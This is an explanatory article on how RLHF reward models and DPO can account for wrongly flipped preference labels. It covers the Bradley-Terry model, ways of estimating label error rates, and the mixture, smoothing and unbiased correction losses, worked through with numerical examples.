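# Should reward models be told that some of their preference labels are wrong?

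## What it means to tell a reward model that labels are unreliable

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number scoring how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to produce the kind of response that scored well. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is used for goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as being clear or helpful.

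The reward model learns its scores from comparisons. A rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, and the record of that choice is a preference label. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that raters are asked to compare answers because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists human annotators, experts, other AI systems and automatic checkers as possible sources of these labels.

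Raters make mistakes because they hurry, misread the question, or, in an example from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reward a confident tone when the answer is wrong. A label that marks the worse response as better is called a flipped label, and the share of flipped labels in a dataset is its error rate, ε. A developer usually knows that ε is above zero and may know roughly how large it is, but doesn't know which labels are flipped. The obvious thing to try is telling the reward model that some of the labels are wrong.

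### How labels become scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the two scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score.

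Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. For each label, take the model's score for the response that the label prefers, subtract its score for the other, and call the result the margin, d. The margin is negative when the model contradicts the label. The standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −ln σ(d)

averaged over all labels. In practice a developer takes an existing language model, replaces its word-predicting output with a layer that produces one number, and minimizes this loss. The team behind *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) did so with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model, and found that a single pass through the human comparisons worked best.

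The loss gives more weight to labels that contradict the model. Each label's effect on the scores is proportional to σ(−d), where d is the model's margin in favor of the answer the label prefers. A label that agrees with the model at a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05, while one that contradicts it at a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.95, about twenty times as much. This helps the model learn from its mistakes when the label is right, but it also means that a wrong label has the most influence when the model was confident in the better answer.

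The Bradley-Terry model allows for some noise. It predicts that raters will split almost evenly on near-ties but will rarely prefer a much worse response. At a reward gap of 5, about one label in 150 should favor the worse response. Real raters make more errors than that because they sometimes click the wrong button even on easy comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made this point in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They assumed that a rater answers uniformly at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers pick the better clip by chance, so the assumption is equivalent to flipping 5% of labels. At a gap of 5, it raises the expected share of labels favoring the worse option from 0.7% to about 5.6%.

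This was an early case of telling a reward model that its labels are unreliable. Christiano and colleagues list the assumption among several changes they found helpful in early experiments, but they don't report how much it helped. It was not among the components they later removed one at a time to see what each contributed. They also did not say where the 10% came from, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes before fitting the figure to data instead.

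Many experiments on wrong labels skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a cheaper route. DPO trains the language model on the preference labels directly. The language model's own probabilities supply the score: how much more probable a response has become, compared with a frozen reference copy of the model. With π for the model in training, π_ref for the frozen copy and β for a constant that sets the scale, the margin is

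d = β [ln(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − ln(π(other) / π_ref(other))]

and the loss is again −ln σ(d). The greater pull of contradicted labels carries over too, and it is not something a developer can just switch off: Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

The DPO and reward model losses have the same form, so a correction for wrong labels devised for DPO can usually be adapted to a reward model. It may not work equally well there, because a DPO margin, unlike a reward model's, depends on how the language model distributes probability over whole texts.

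### What counts as a wrong label

The same error rate can cover very different kinds of error. Researchers often simulate random errors, which flip every label with equal probability, because they are easy to generate. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, simulates raters who choose with Bradley-Terry noise, then reverses each choice with probability ε. This separates two sources of error that are mixed together in a real dataset. If a developer checks a sample of labels and finds 20% of them wrong, some will be near-ties of the kind the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for, and the rest will be plain mistakes that it does not account for.

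Raters tend to share systematic errors, which depend on features of the responses. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting, answers that flatter the user's opinions, and answers that merely begin well. Random errors largely cancel out with enough data, but systematic errors don't because they all favour the same features. From the labels alone, a reward model cannot distinguish "raters wrongly favour long answers" from "long answers are better", and more data of the same kind only makes it more confident in the preference it has learned.

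Labels can also conflict without anybody having made a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 such cases from each of two datasets and found that raters disagreed about how an answer should be laid out, about personal taste, and about whether and how a model should refuse a request. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which raters disagreed on over 30% of examples and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of the disagreements. If the disagreement rate is 30%, visible errors affect fewer than 8 examples in 100, though this count misses errors that all the raters share. A developer who treated the 30% as an error rate would be warning the model against a lot of sound information.

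Papers disagree about where legitimate disagreement ends and labeling error begins. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) allows raters to differ over whether the worse response is mediocre or bad, as long as they agree on which response is worse, and it filters out logically inconsistent labels as errors. *Diverging Preferences* covers cases where the order itself is open to disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that some labels come from raters who had no preference until they were asked for one. Such a label is neither right nor wrong, and it is no more informative than a coin toss. These cases are hard to tell apart once the labels have been collected. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read the responses and found that re-reading was associated with agreement, while long, looping reading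 paths were associated with disagreement. These patterns offer a clue to why raters disagree, but they are far from a reliable test.

### Two kinds of warning and four places to put them

A general warning, such as "about one in five of these labels is wrong", indicates that errors exist, and perhaps how many, but not which labels are wrong. A located warning indicates how far to trust a particular label, rater or kind of comparison. For example, a particular rater may err a third of the time, or labels may deserve little trust when one response is three times as long as the other. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) represents both kinds of warning by giving each label a weight from 0 to 1, where 1 means trust the label, ½ means ignore it and 0 means believe the opposite. A general warning sets every weight to 1 − ε, where ε is the assumed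 error rate, while a located warning lets the weights vary between comparisons.

Telling a reward model that labels are unreliable means changing something that affects its training or its input. There are four possible ways to do this.

The first is the loss, which a developer can rewrite to account for a share ε of flipped labels, as Christiano and colleagues did, or to give some labels less weight.

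The second is the data. Each record can carry the rater's confidence, the rater's identity, or a soft label (a probability or strength of preference) instead of just a choice. If seven of ten raters chose A, the soft label is 0.7. In a simple version of this, Christiano and colleagues let raters declare two clips equally good and recorded half the preference for each. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds soft labels from four public datasets in which several raters judged each comparison. Developers often collect such information but discard it before training. Lambert describes rating forms with five or eight grades, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and says developers commonly reduce the answers to a plain choice.

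The third place exists only when the judge is a language model that compares responses by following written instructions. Lambert reproduces a widely copied prompt that warns such a judge about its own biases, telling it not to be swayed by the order or length of the responses. A developer who shows the judge other raters' verdicts could also warn it about those by stating how often they are right. Experiments such as those in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) have measured how language models respond to a stated accuracy.

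The fourth is the text of the training examples. The warning is a sentence next to the labels or answers that may be wrong, included in the hope that a language model trained on them will learn something different than it would without the warning.

A conventional reward model, which outputs one score, can be told that labels are unreliable only through the loss and the data. Although the model reads text, adding "some labels are wrong" to every prompt would not be enough, because the loss would still treat every label as correct. And since the sentence would appear in every example, training would not teach the model to attach any meaning to it.

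### What one label is worth

A small calculation shows what a general warning can change. Suppose that one of two responses is definitely better, that each is equally likely to be the better one before any label arrives, and that a label is wrong with probability ε. After one label for A, the odds that A is better are (1 − ε) to ε. The natural logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, is the convenient measure, because independent pieces of evidence then simply add up. One label is worth

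ln((1 − ε) / ε)

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with proving that this is the best possible weight for a vote when the judges err independently and their accuracies are known.

| Error rate ε | Worth of one label (log-odds) | Confidence after two labels against one | Confidence after three labels that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
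| 5% | 2.94 | 95% | 99.99% |
| 20% | 1.39 | 80% | 98.5% |
| 40% | 0.41 | 60% | 77% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |

With two labels for A and one for B, the B label cancels one of the A labels. The remaining A label gives 80% confidence in A at an error rate of ε = 0.2. A stays ahead whether the error rate is 5% or 40%. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) notes that multiplying every judge's weight by the same factor doesn't change the verdict, and a general warning rescales the labels' weights in this way for any ε below one half.

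Telling a reward model which labels are less reliable can change which response it scores higher. Suppose one label favors B and comes from a rater who errs 5% of the time, while two labels favor A and come from raters who err 20% of the time. The labels contribute log-odds of 2.94 for B and 2.77 for A, so B is slightly more likely to be the better response, at 54%. A model given only the average error rate of the three, 15%, would have been 85% confident in A.

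The calculations also assume that the raters err independently. If three raters share a bias and always make the same mistakes, their three labels provide no more evidence than one, and the right confidence at ε = 0.2 is 80%, not 98.5%. The error rate is the same in both cases, so telling a learner the rate does not protect it from this overconfidence.

On this evidence, a general warning looks nearly useless for deciding between two responses. But a reward model seldom has several votes to count on one comparison. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* reports that the major public preference datasets have either a single rater per comparison or a single merged label. The model therefore has to weigh labels on different comparisons against one another, using what the responses have in common, and ε can make more difference there. Suppose the rest of the data has made a learner 95% sure that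 A is better, and the next label favors B. If ε is zero, the learner has to accept that B is better. If ε is 5%, it should consider A and B equally likely to be better. If ε is 20%, it should remain 83% sure of A and conclude that this label is probably flipped, even though nobody flagged that label in particular.

But the 95% came from other labels of the same doubtful quality. If a learner has little else to check its labels against, can it weigh them better by knowing only ε, and not which labels are suspect?

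## Estimating how many labels are wrong

Whether to tell a reward model that some of its labels are wrong depends partly on how well anyone can know the fraction that are wrong, ε. A developer can estimate it by measuring how often raters agree, asking the same rater twice, having experts check a sample, or running software that flags suspicious labels. Each method counts some things that are not errors and misses some that are, so different methods can give very different estimates for the same dataset.

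### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose two raters judge the same comparison, one response is truly better, and each rater errs independently with probability ε. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

A = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Since 2A − 1 = (1 − 2ε)², a developer who has measured A can solve for the error rate:

ε = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

If raters agree on 68% of comparisons, the square root is 0.6 and ε is 0.2. The raters disagree more often than either of them errs, because a mistake by either one can cause a disagreement.

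An error rate of 0.8 would also produce 68% agreement, so the developer has to assume that raters are right more often than wrong. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), which learns the scores and each rater's trustworthiness together, has the same ambiguity. Its method starts with equal trust in all raters and relies on a reliable majority to move the scores towards the true ranking instead of its reverse.

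The formula underestimates ε when raters make the same errors. Suppose every rater wrongly picks the longer answer on 10% of comparisons, and errs independently on one in nine of the others. Each rater is wrong 20% of the time, but two raters agree on 82% of comparisons, so the formula gives an error rate of 10%. The formula also underestimates ε when some comparisons are harder than others. If raters never err on half of the comparisons and err independently 40% of the time on the other half, the formula gives 14% instead of 20%.

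Differences in taste raise the estimate. Suppose nobody makes a mistake, but people's tastes are evenly split on 40% of the comparisons. Two raters then agree 80% of the time, and the formula gives an error rate of 11%.

An experiment with crystals shows how many errors raters can share. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, asked ten researchers to judge the same 200 pairs of crystals and pick the one with the flatter electronic band, a feature physicists look for in diagrams. Two experts agreed on 86.5% of pairs on average, which would imply an error rate of about 7% if their errors were independent. But the experts' majority choice differed from a numerical flatness score on 17% of the pairs where both gave a result.

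If the experts had made independent errors relative to that score, two experts with error rates e₁ and e₂ would have disagreed on a share e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁) of pairs. In 44 of the 45 pairings of experts, they disagreed less than that. Some of this gap arose because certain pairs were hard for everyone. Okabe and colleagues simulated raters who found the same pairs hard but shared no criterion. The simulated gap was on average half as large as the real one, and none of the 400 simulations matched it. They conclude that the experts shared a criterion that the score lacked. If the score were the truth, the same data would show that the ten raters shared a bias, and their high agreement would have hidden much of it.

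### Asking the same rater twice

Having the same rater repeat a comparison removes differences in taste between people from the estimate. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants rejudged 75 comparisons in total without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time, which corresponds to an error rate of 20% under the formula. With so few repeats, sampling error alone means the rate could be anywhere from about 13% to a little over 30%.

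Participants who first called an answer "much better" preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". These figures imply error rates of 15% and 29%. All of these estimates may be too high, because the study apparently counted an answer of "about the same" the second time as a disagreement. Such ties made up 18% of the judgments in the main dataset. If 18% of the repeats were also ties, participants who picked a side the second time picked the same one 83% of the time, and the overall error rate falls from 20% to 9%.

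Repeat labels can't reveal errors that a rater makes consistently. Someone who is swayed by a confident tone will probably be swayed by it again three days later. The problem is worse with machine raters. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found that a language model scoring sections of research articles was more consistent with its own earlier judgments than human annotators were with theirs, but warns that the model may have been repeating the same bias each time.

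Sometimes the rater has no stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes a rater in the PRISM dataset who scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The measured rate of such conflicts depends heavily on how they are counted. The paper's main analysis of PRISM finds scores at least 15 points apart in 20% of 683 near-identical pairs, while an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold finds such gaps in 55% of 43,933 pairs.

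The paper recommends repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15–20 repeats per rater. In its example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 job. If the true error rate were 20%, 500 repeats would typically place it between about 17% and 24%. Twenty repeats might expose a rater who answers at random but are far too few to measure that rater's error rate.

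A developer might prefer to remove inconsistent raters, and the same paper shows how much this can change the labels. It used PluriHarms, a dataset of 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. For each rater, it measured how widely the scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random selections of that rater's scores. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave scores 13.2 points higher on average.

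This doesn't mean that 18.6% of the original verdicts were wrong. Prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, so a careful rater who scores mild prompts low and dangerous ones high can look inconsistent by this measure, and will have a lower average than someone who scores the whole theme near 100. In simulations with five raters per prompt, using only the consistent half changed 17 verdicts compared with using everyone, and using only the inconsistent half changed 11. These data don't show which half was right, and the paper leaves open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

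### Having experts check a sample

Experts can catch errors that ordinary raters share, provided the experts don't make the same ones. The developer draws a random sample of labels and asks experts to judge the comparisons without seeing the original choices. If the experts disagree with 20% of 400 labels, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points.

Experts also make mistakes. If they err independently with probability e, they will contradict a share D = ε(1 − e) + e(1 − ε) of the labels, so

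ε = (D − e) / (1 − 2e)

If experts err 5% of the time and contradict 23% of the labels, the estimated label error rate is 20%. Correcting for the experts' errors matters most when few labels are wrong. If only 2% of labels were wrong, the same experts would contradict 6.8% of them, mostly through their own mistakes.

Such corrections don't help if the checker and the raters apply different standards. In the crystal study, 21% of the votes collected with the training labels contradicted the flatness score, but Okabe and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of the training labels were flipped. A developer who treated the score as the correct answer would have overestimated the error rate by a factor of about four.

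The same can happen with chat responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model judge that had the participants' personal information agreed with only 59.6% of their clear preferences. Treating that judge as the expert would imply that about 40% of these preferences were labeled wrongly, even though the participants were saying which answers they would like to receive.

### Flagging labels automatically

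Software can look for wrong labels without new judgments. Cleanlab, an open-source library, relies on a classifier trained on the dataset's own labels. The classifier predicts labels it did not see in training, and Cleanlab flags those that the predictions confidently contradict. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab to estimate the error rates of five public datasets, which guided how much data their training method should ignore.

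| Dataset | Raters | Samples | Flagged | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | Humans | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

The two largest figures are hard to believe as rates of random error. If random errors had flipped 47.77% of the labels in SHP, a dataset built from votes on Reddit comments, even a perfect model could predict only about 52% of the labels it hadn't seen. Developers can use the same reasoning to set an upper limit on random errors, which can't flip a larger share of labels than a model fails to predict. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of participants' clear preferences, so random errors can account for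 at most about 27% of those labels. This limit doesn't apply to systematic errors, because a model can learn to predict them.

The large figures more likely arose because the classifier's task was very hard. Pan and colleagues train their models on single responses instead of pairs. In HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, each response has its own rating, which they convert to high or low. HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations from Anthropic, and SHP record which of two responses won. The 321,600 samples are exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF's training set, which suggests that the classifier had to predict whether each response had won without being given the other response. A good response may lose to a better one, so a classifier that judged quality well would contradict many correct labels. The paper doesn't specify the classifier or the threshold for flagging, so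 this explanation is an inference.

HH-RLHF may still have more errors than most datasets. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) deliberately flipped labels and found that predictions became uncertain sooner in models trained on HH-RLHF than in models trained on most of the other datasets. The paper suggests that HH-RLHF's labels may have been noisier from the start. But it also found that HH-RLHF has many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback, which could also explain the result, because predictions about similar responses are less confident to begin with. The 39% probably includes both wrong labels and hard comparisons, in unknown proportions.

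The low estimates also need caution, because a classifier trained on systematically wrong labels can learn the raters' bias and then fail to flag the errors. UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4, and a single model that rates consistently may be easy to predict even when it is wrong. Pan and colleagues nevertheless treat the three datasets with low estimates as ground truth in their experiments.

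### Close calls and random flips

Raters who struggle with close calls can produce almost the same data as raters who flip labels at random. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates mistakes on close calls by giving each label a probability σ(βg) of being correct, where g is the gap between the two true scores and β is the rater's quality. Labels are random at β = 0 and almost all correct at very high β. Halving β has the same effect as halving every gap. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), halving β means that a pair raters labeled correctly 90% of the time is labeled correctly only 75% of the time.

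Random flips can be added to this model. If ε now stands only for those extra flips, the chance of a correct label is

ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(βg)

The table below compares a rater who only has trouble with close calls (β = 0.75, ε = 0) with one who sees differences between responses more clearly but flips 10% of labels at random (β = 1, ε = 0.1).

| True gap g | Correct labels, close-call errors only | Correct labels, with 10% random flips |
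|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| 1 | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| 2 | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 90.5% | 86.2% |
| 5 | 97.7% | 89.5% |

Up to a gap of 2, the raters differ by about one percentage point, and telling them apart would take thousands of labels. The difference becomes clear only when one response is far better than the other. A dataset of similar responses contains few such comparisons.

A developer doesn't know the true gaps either, because the reward model has to infer them from the same labels. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) points out that multiplying the reward weights and the raters' noise level by the same number leaves every Bradley-Terry probability unchanged, so the labels don't determine the scale of the scores. A model can account for contradictory labels with small gaps and few random flips, or with larger gaps and more flips.

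Repeated or checked labels on easy comparisons help separate mistakes from close calls, because the responses in an easy comparison aren't too close to call. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants reversed or dropped about a quarter of even their "much better" choices when asked again. This suggests that close calls don't explain all the inconsistency, though some participants may have changed their minds.

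Okabe and colleagues tried to separate ε from the scale of the scores without such labels. They trained a model on four-fifths of the comparisons, froze its scores, and estimated ε and the scale together on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every comparison had been held out. They needed held-out comparisons because the model fitted its training labels almost perfectly, which left few contradictions to count. They also had to discourage extreme values of the scale. As the scale grows without limit, the model's predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, and every label that contradicts them has to count as a random flip.

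To test the method, they flipped a known share of the labels on 2,714 comparisons that had been labelled according to the flatness score. With 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% of labels flipped, the estimates were 1.6%, 3.5%, 9.5% and 27.8%. For the experts' labels, the estimate was 5%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 9.2%. When they replaced their margin with an approximation used in DPO for image-generating models, the estimate for the same expert labels rose to 20%. The approximation had also given 21% on the test data with no flipped labels, which is good evidence against it. A developer who hadn't run that test would have had no obvious reason to doubt the 20%.

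Even an accurate count of wrong labels may be the wrong number to put into the loss, because the loss already allows for some wrong labels when two responses have close scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them favored the response with the lower true score. An expert who made no mistakes would report that about a third of those labels were wrong, but the right ε to add to the loss would be zero.

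## Putting a known error rate into the training loss

Several published losses take an error rate ε, chosen by the developer, as an input. Here ε is the rate of flipped labels beyond the mistakes on close calls that the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for. The losses differ most in how they treat labels that contradict a confident model, which are the ones most likely to be wrong.

The losses can all be compared on one example. The label prefers A, but the model scores B higher by 3, so the margin d is −3. The error rate ε is 0.2. The quantity to compare is the push towards the label, which is the rate at which the loss falls as d rises. Under the standard loss, this is the weight σ(−d), or 0.953 here.

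### Counting both ways a label can arise

A label for A can arise in two ways. Either the rater chose A and the record is accurate, or the rater chose B and something reversed the record. Adding the two probabilities gives

P(label) = (1 − ε) σ(d) + ε σ(−d)

and the loss is −ln P(label). This is the mixture loss. Copas, in *Binary regression models for contaminated data* (1988), proposed a model of this kind for yes-or-no data in which a small number of answers are misrecorded. Hung, Jou and Huang (2016), in *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities*, describe his version as having one constant error rate for both answers. The assumption of occasional random answers by Christiano and colleagues is the same model with ε = 0.05.

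Differentiating the loss gives the push:

(1 − 2ε) σ(d) σ(−d) / P(label)

In the test case, σ(−3) is 0.0474 and σ(3) is 0.9526. The probability of the label is 0.8 × 0.0474 + 0.2 × 0.9526 = 0.2285, and the numerator is 0.6 × 0.0474 × 0.9526 = 0.0271. The push is 0.0271 / 0.2285 = 0.119, an eighth of its size under the standard loss.

This happens because the label has an 83% chance of being flipped. Of the 0.2285, the reversed route contributes 0.1905 and the accurate route 0.0379. If q is the chance of a flip, the formula for the push simplifies to σ(−d) − q, which here is 0.953 − 0.834 = 0.119.

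The log-odds that a label is not flipped are

ln((1 − ε) / ε) + d

The first term is the evidence from a single label, 1.39 at ε = 0.2, and the margin is added to it. In the test case the total is −1.61. At this error rate, a label is more likely wrong than right once the model's margin against it exceeds 1.39. The developer supplied only the general error rate, which was combined with the model's margin to estimate how likely this particular label is to be wrong.

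At the start of training, when all margins are near zero, q is about 20% for every label, so the mixture only multiplies every gradient by 0.6. It starts to treat labels differently only as the model learns to tell responses apart. The margins may also be wrong. If systematic errors have taught the model to prefer long answers, a correct label for a short answer can easily end up with a margin of −3, and the mixture will discount it as heavily as a real mistake.

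The gradient of the mixture loss peaks in magnitude at 0.333, at a margin of −0.69, and shrinks as the model disagrees more strongly with the label. The loss on a single label can't exceed −ln ε, or 1.61 here. That limits the damage from a flipped label, but it also means a confidently wrong model learns little from the labels that could correct it.

Hung and colleagues raise a different objection. They write the push as a weight times the gap between the label and its predicted probability, and point out that the weight depends only on the size of the margin, so it is small for every clear-cut comparison, including the correctly labeled ones. They are right about the weight, but a label that agrees with the model loses much less of its push than the weight alone implies. At a margin of 3 in either direction, the weight is 0.154. A label that agrees with the model starts with a push of only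 0.047 and keeps 74% of it, while a label that contradicts the model keeps 12% of its push.

### Smoothing every label

Label smoothing replaces the plain choice with a soft label of 1 − ε:

loss = −(1 − ε) ln σ(d) − ε ln σ(−d)

Mitchell proposed this for DPO in a 2023 note and called it conservative DPO, or cDPO. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives it from the mixture by taking the logarithm of each term separately instead of the logarithm of the sum. By Jensen's inequality, this can only make the loss larger. In the test case, the loss rises from 1.48 to 2.45.

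With that small change in the algebra, smoothing subtracts the average chance of a flip from every label's push, whatever the model has learned, while the mixture subtracts the chance that the particular label is flipped. The push is now σ(−d) − ε, or 0.953 − 0.2 = 0.753, so a suspicious label loses about a fifth of its push.

Smoothing has a larger effect on labels that agree with the model. At a margin of 3, the push under smoothing is 0.047 − 0.2 = −0.153, so training reduces the margin. The push is zero where σ(−d) = ε, so smoothing caps the margin d at ln((1 − ε) / ε), which is 1.39 for ε = 0.2.

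The cap is useful for a large model that can memorize its training data. If each comparison has one label, such a model can keep lowering the standard loss by raising every margin, whereas the smoothed loss is lowest at a finite margin. The same cap applies to flipped labels, so a model that memorizes everything will still score the worse response higher on those comparisons, but by 1.39, which is less harmful than a margin of 10.

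### Undoing the flips on average

The remaining approach asks for a loss that, averaged over the random flips, equals the standard loss on the clean labels. Write L(d) for the standard loss −ln σ(d) and M(d) for the corrected one. If the true choice has margin d, the recorded label has margin d with probability 1 − ε and −d with probability ε. The same holds with the signs swapped, so M has to satisfy two equations:

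(1 − ε) M(d) + ε M(−d) = L(d)

(1 − ε) M(−d) + ε M(d) = L(−d)

Multiply the first by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtract. The M(−d) terms cancel, and because (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε,

M(d) = [(1 − ε) L(d) − ε L(−d)] / (1 − 2ε)

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues gave this construction for general yes-or-no classification in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), allowing a different error rate for each answer. Chowdhury and colleagues applied it to DPO as robust DPO (rDPO) and showed that it also applies to reward models.

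This loss gives a push of σ(−d) + ε / (1 − 2ε), so the label most likely to be wrong gets the largest push in the wrong direction. In the test case, the push is 0.953 + 0.333 = 1.286, more than the standard loss gives and almost eleven times what the mixture gives.

This is deliberate, and the average push is correct. Suppose A is better, the rater would always say so, and the model already scores A higher than B by 3. The label is correct four times in five, giving a push of 0.381 towards A, and flipped one time in five, giving a push of 1.286 towards B. The average push towards A is 0.8 × 0.381 − 0.2 × 1.286 = 0.047, which is what the standard loss would give with clean labels. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their loss moves the model more strongly in the wrong direction on flipped pairs, and rely on the correct labels to outnumber them.

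The loss can be correct on average even when its values on individual labels are far off. In this example it is −0.95 on a correct label and 4.05 on a flipped one, which average to the clean value of 0.05. The standard deviation is 2, about forty times that clean value. The errors therefore cancel only over many labels on the same comparison, or on comparisons similar enough that the model treats them alike.

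The identity L(−d) − L(d) = d makes the relation to smoothing plain:

smoothing: L(d) + εd

unbiased correction: L(d) − εd / (1 − 2ε)

Compared with the standard loss, smoothing penalizes larger margins, while the unbiased correction with the same ε rewards them. The unbiased loss on a single pair keeps falling as the margin grows, with no lower bound. With ε = 0.2, it is about −3.3 at a margin of 10 and about −33 at a margin of 100. Only contrary labels on similar comparisons limit the margin, and a model that memorizes each pair separately can avoid that limit.

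Natarajan and colleagues avoid this problem in their proofs by assuming a bounded loss, and Chowdhury and colleagues avoid it by limiting the size of the model's parameters and outputs. A practical advantage of the straight-line term is that it doesn't change the curvature of the loss. If the scorer is a weighted sum of fixed features, the unbiased loss stays convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. It could with the mixture loss, which isn't guaranteed to be convex.

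The table shows the push under each loss at ε = 0.2, along with q, the mixture's probability that the label is flipped. A negative push lowers the margin.

| Margin d | Chance flipped, q | Standard | Mixture | Smoothing | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 83% | 0.953 | 0.119 | 0.753 | 1.286 |
| −1 | 40% | 0.731 | 0.326 | 0.531 | 1.064 |
| 0 | 20% | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.833 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.269 | 0.185 | 0.069 | 0.602 |
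| 3 | 1% | 0.047 | 0.035 | −0.153 | 0.381 |

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compare the same gradients and favor the mixture loss, though they estimate a separate error rate ε for each pair.

### Where the scores end up

With plenty of labels, the learned reward gap between two responses settles where the opposing gradients from their labels balance. If labels are flipped at random with probability ε = 0.2, a response that should win 95% of comparisons wins 77%. The standard loss fits the 77%, so the reward model learns a smaller gap than the true preference implies.

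The next table assumes unlimited labels on each comparison, a fifth of them flipped, and a model free to fit each comparison separately.

| True gap | Standard | Smoothing | Mixture or unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 0.68 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.36 | 0.74 | 5 |

Label smoothing shrinks the gaps between scores a second time, because it adds artificial flips to labels that already contain real ones. It reduces overconfidence on limited data but doesn't restore the true scores.

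Chowdhury and colleagues criticize both smoothing and the mixture as biased because neither loss equals the clean loss on average. The bias affects the scores learned with smoothing but matters little for the mixture. A biased loss can still have its minimum in the right place, and the mixture is the exact likelihood of the noisy labels, so with the correct ε and enough data it finds the true gaps.

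Small gaps shrink to about 1 − 2ε of their true size, or 60% here. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* credits Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998) with the general result that, when errors are unrelated to the features, a feature's apparent effect on the answer differs from its true effect in proportion to the sum of the two error rates. Larger gaps shrink more, and no gap can appear larger than 1.39.

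Correcting for this can also make the estimates too large. Copas found that fits designed to resist outliers gave larger coefficients than the ordinary method, and concluded that they needed some shrinking. For example, suppose the better response wins 90% of clean labels but the developer sets ε to 0.2. The mixture then predicts a win rate below 80% at any finite gap, so the estimated gap grows without limit.

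### Direction and scale

The standard column of the table still rises from top to bottom. Every gap has shrunk, but the better response still scores higher, and larger gaps remain larger than smaller ones. Preserving this order is enough for many purposes.

A score can be pictured as a weighted sum of features such as accuracy, clarity and length. The ratios between the weights are the estimate's direction, which alone determines how responses rank. The overall size of the weights is its scale. Randomly flipped labels always affect the scale, but whether they affect the direction depends on the comparisons in the dataset.

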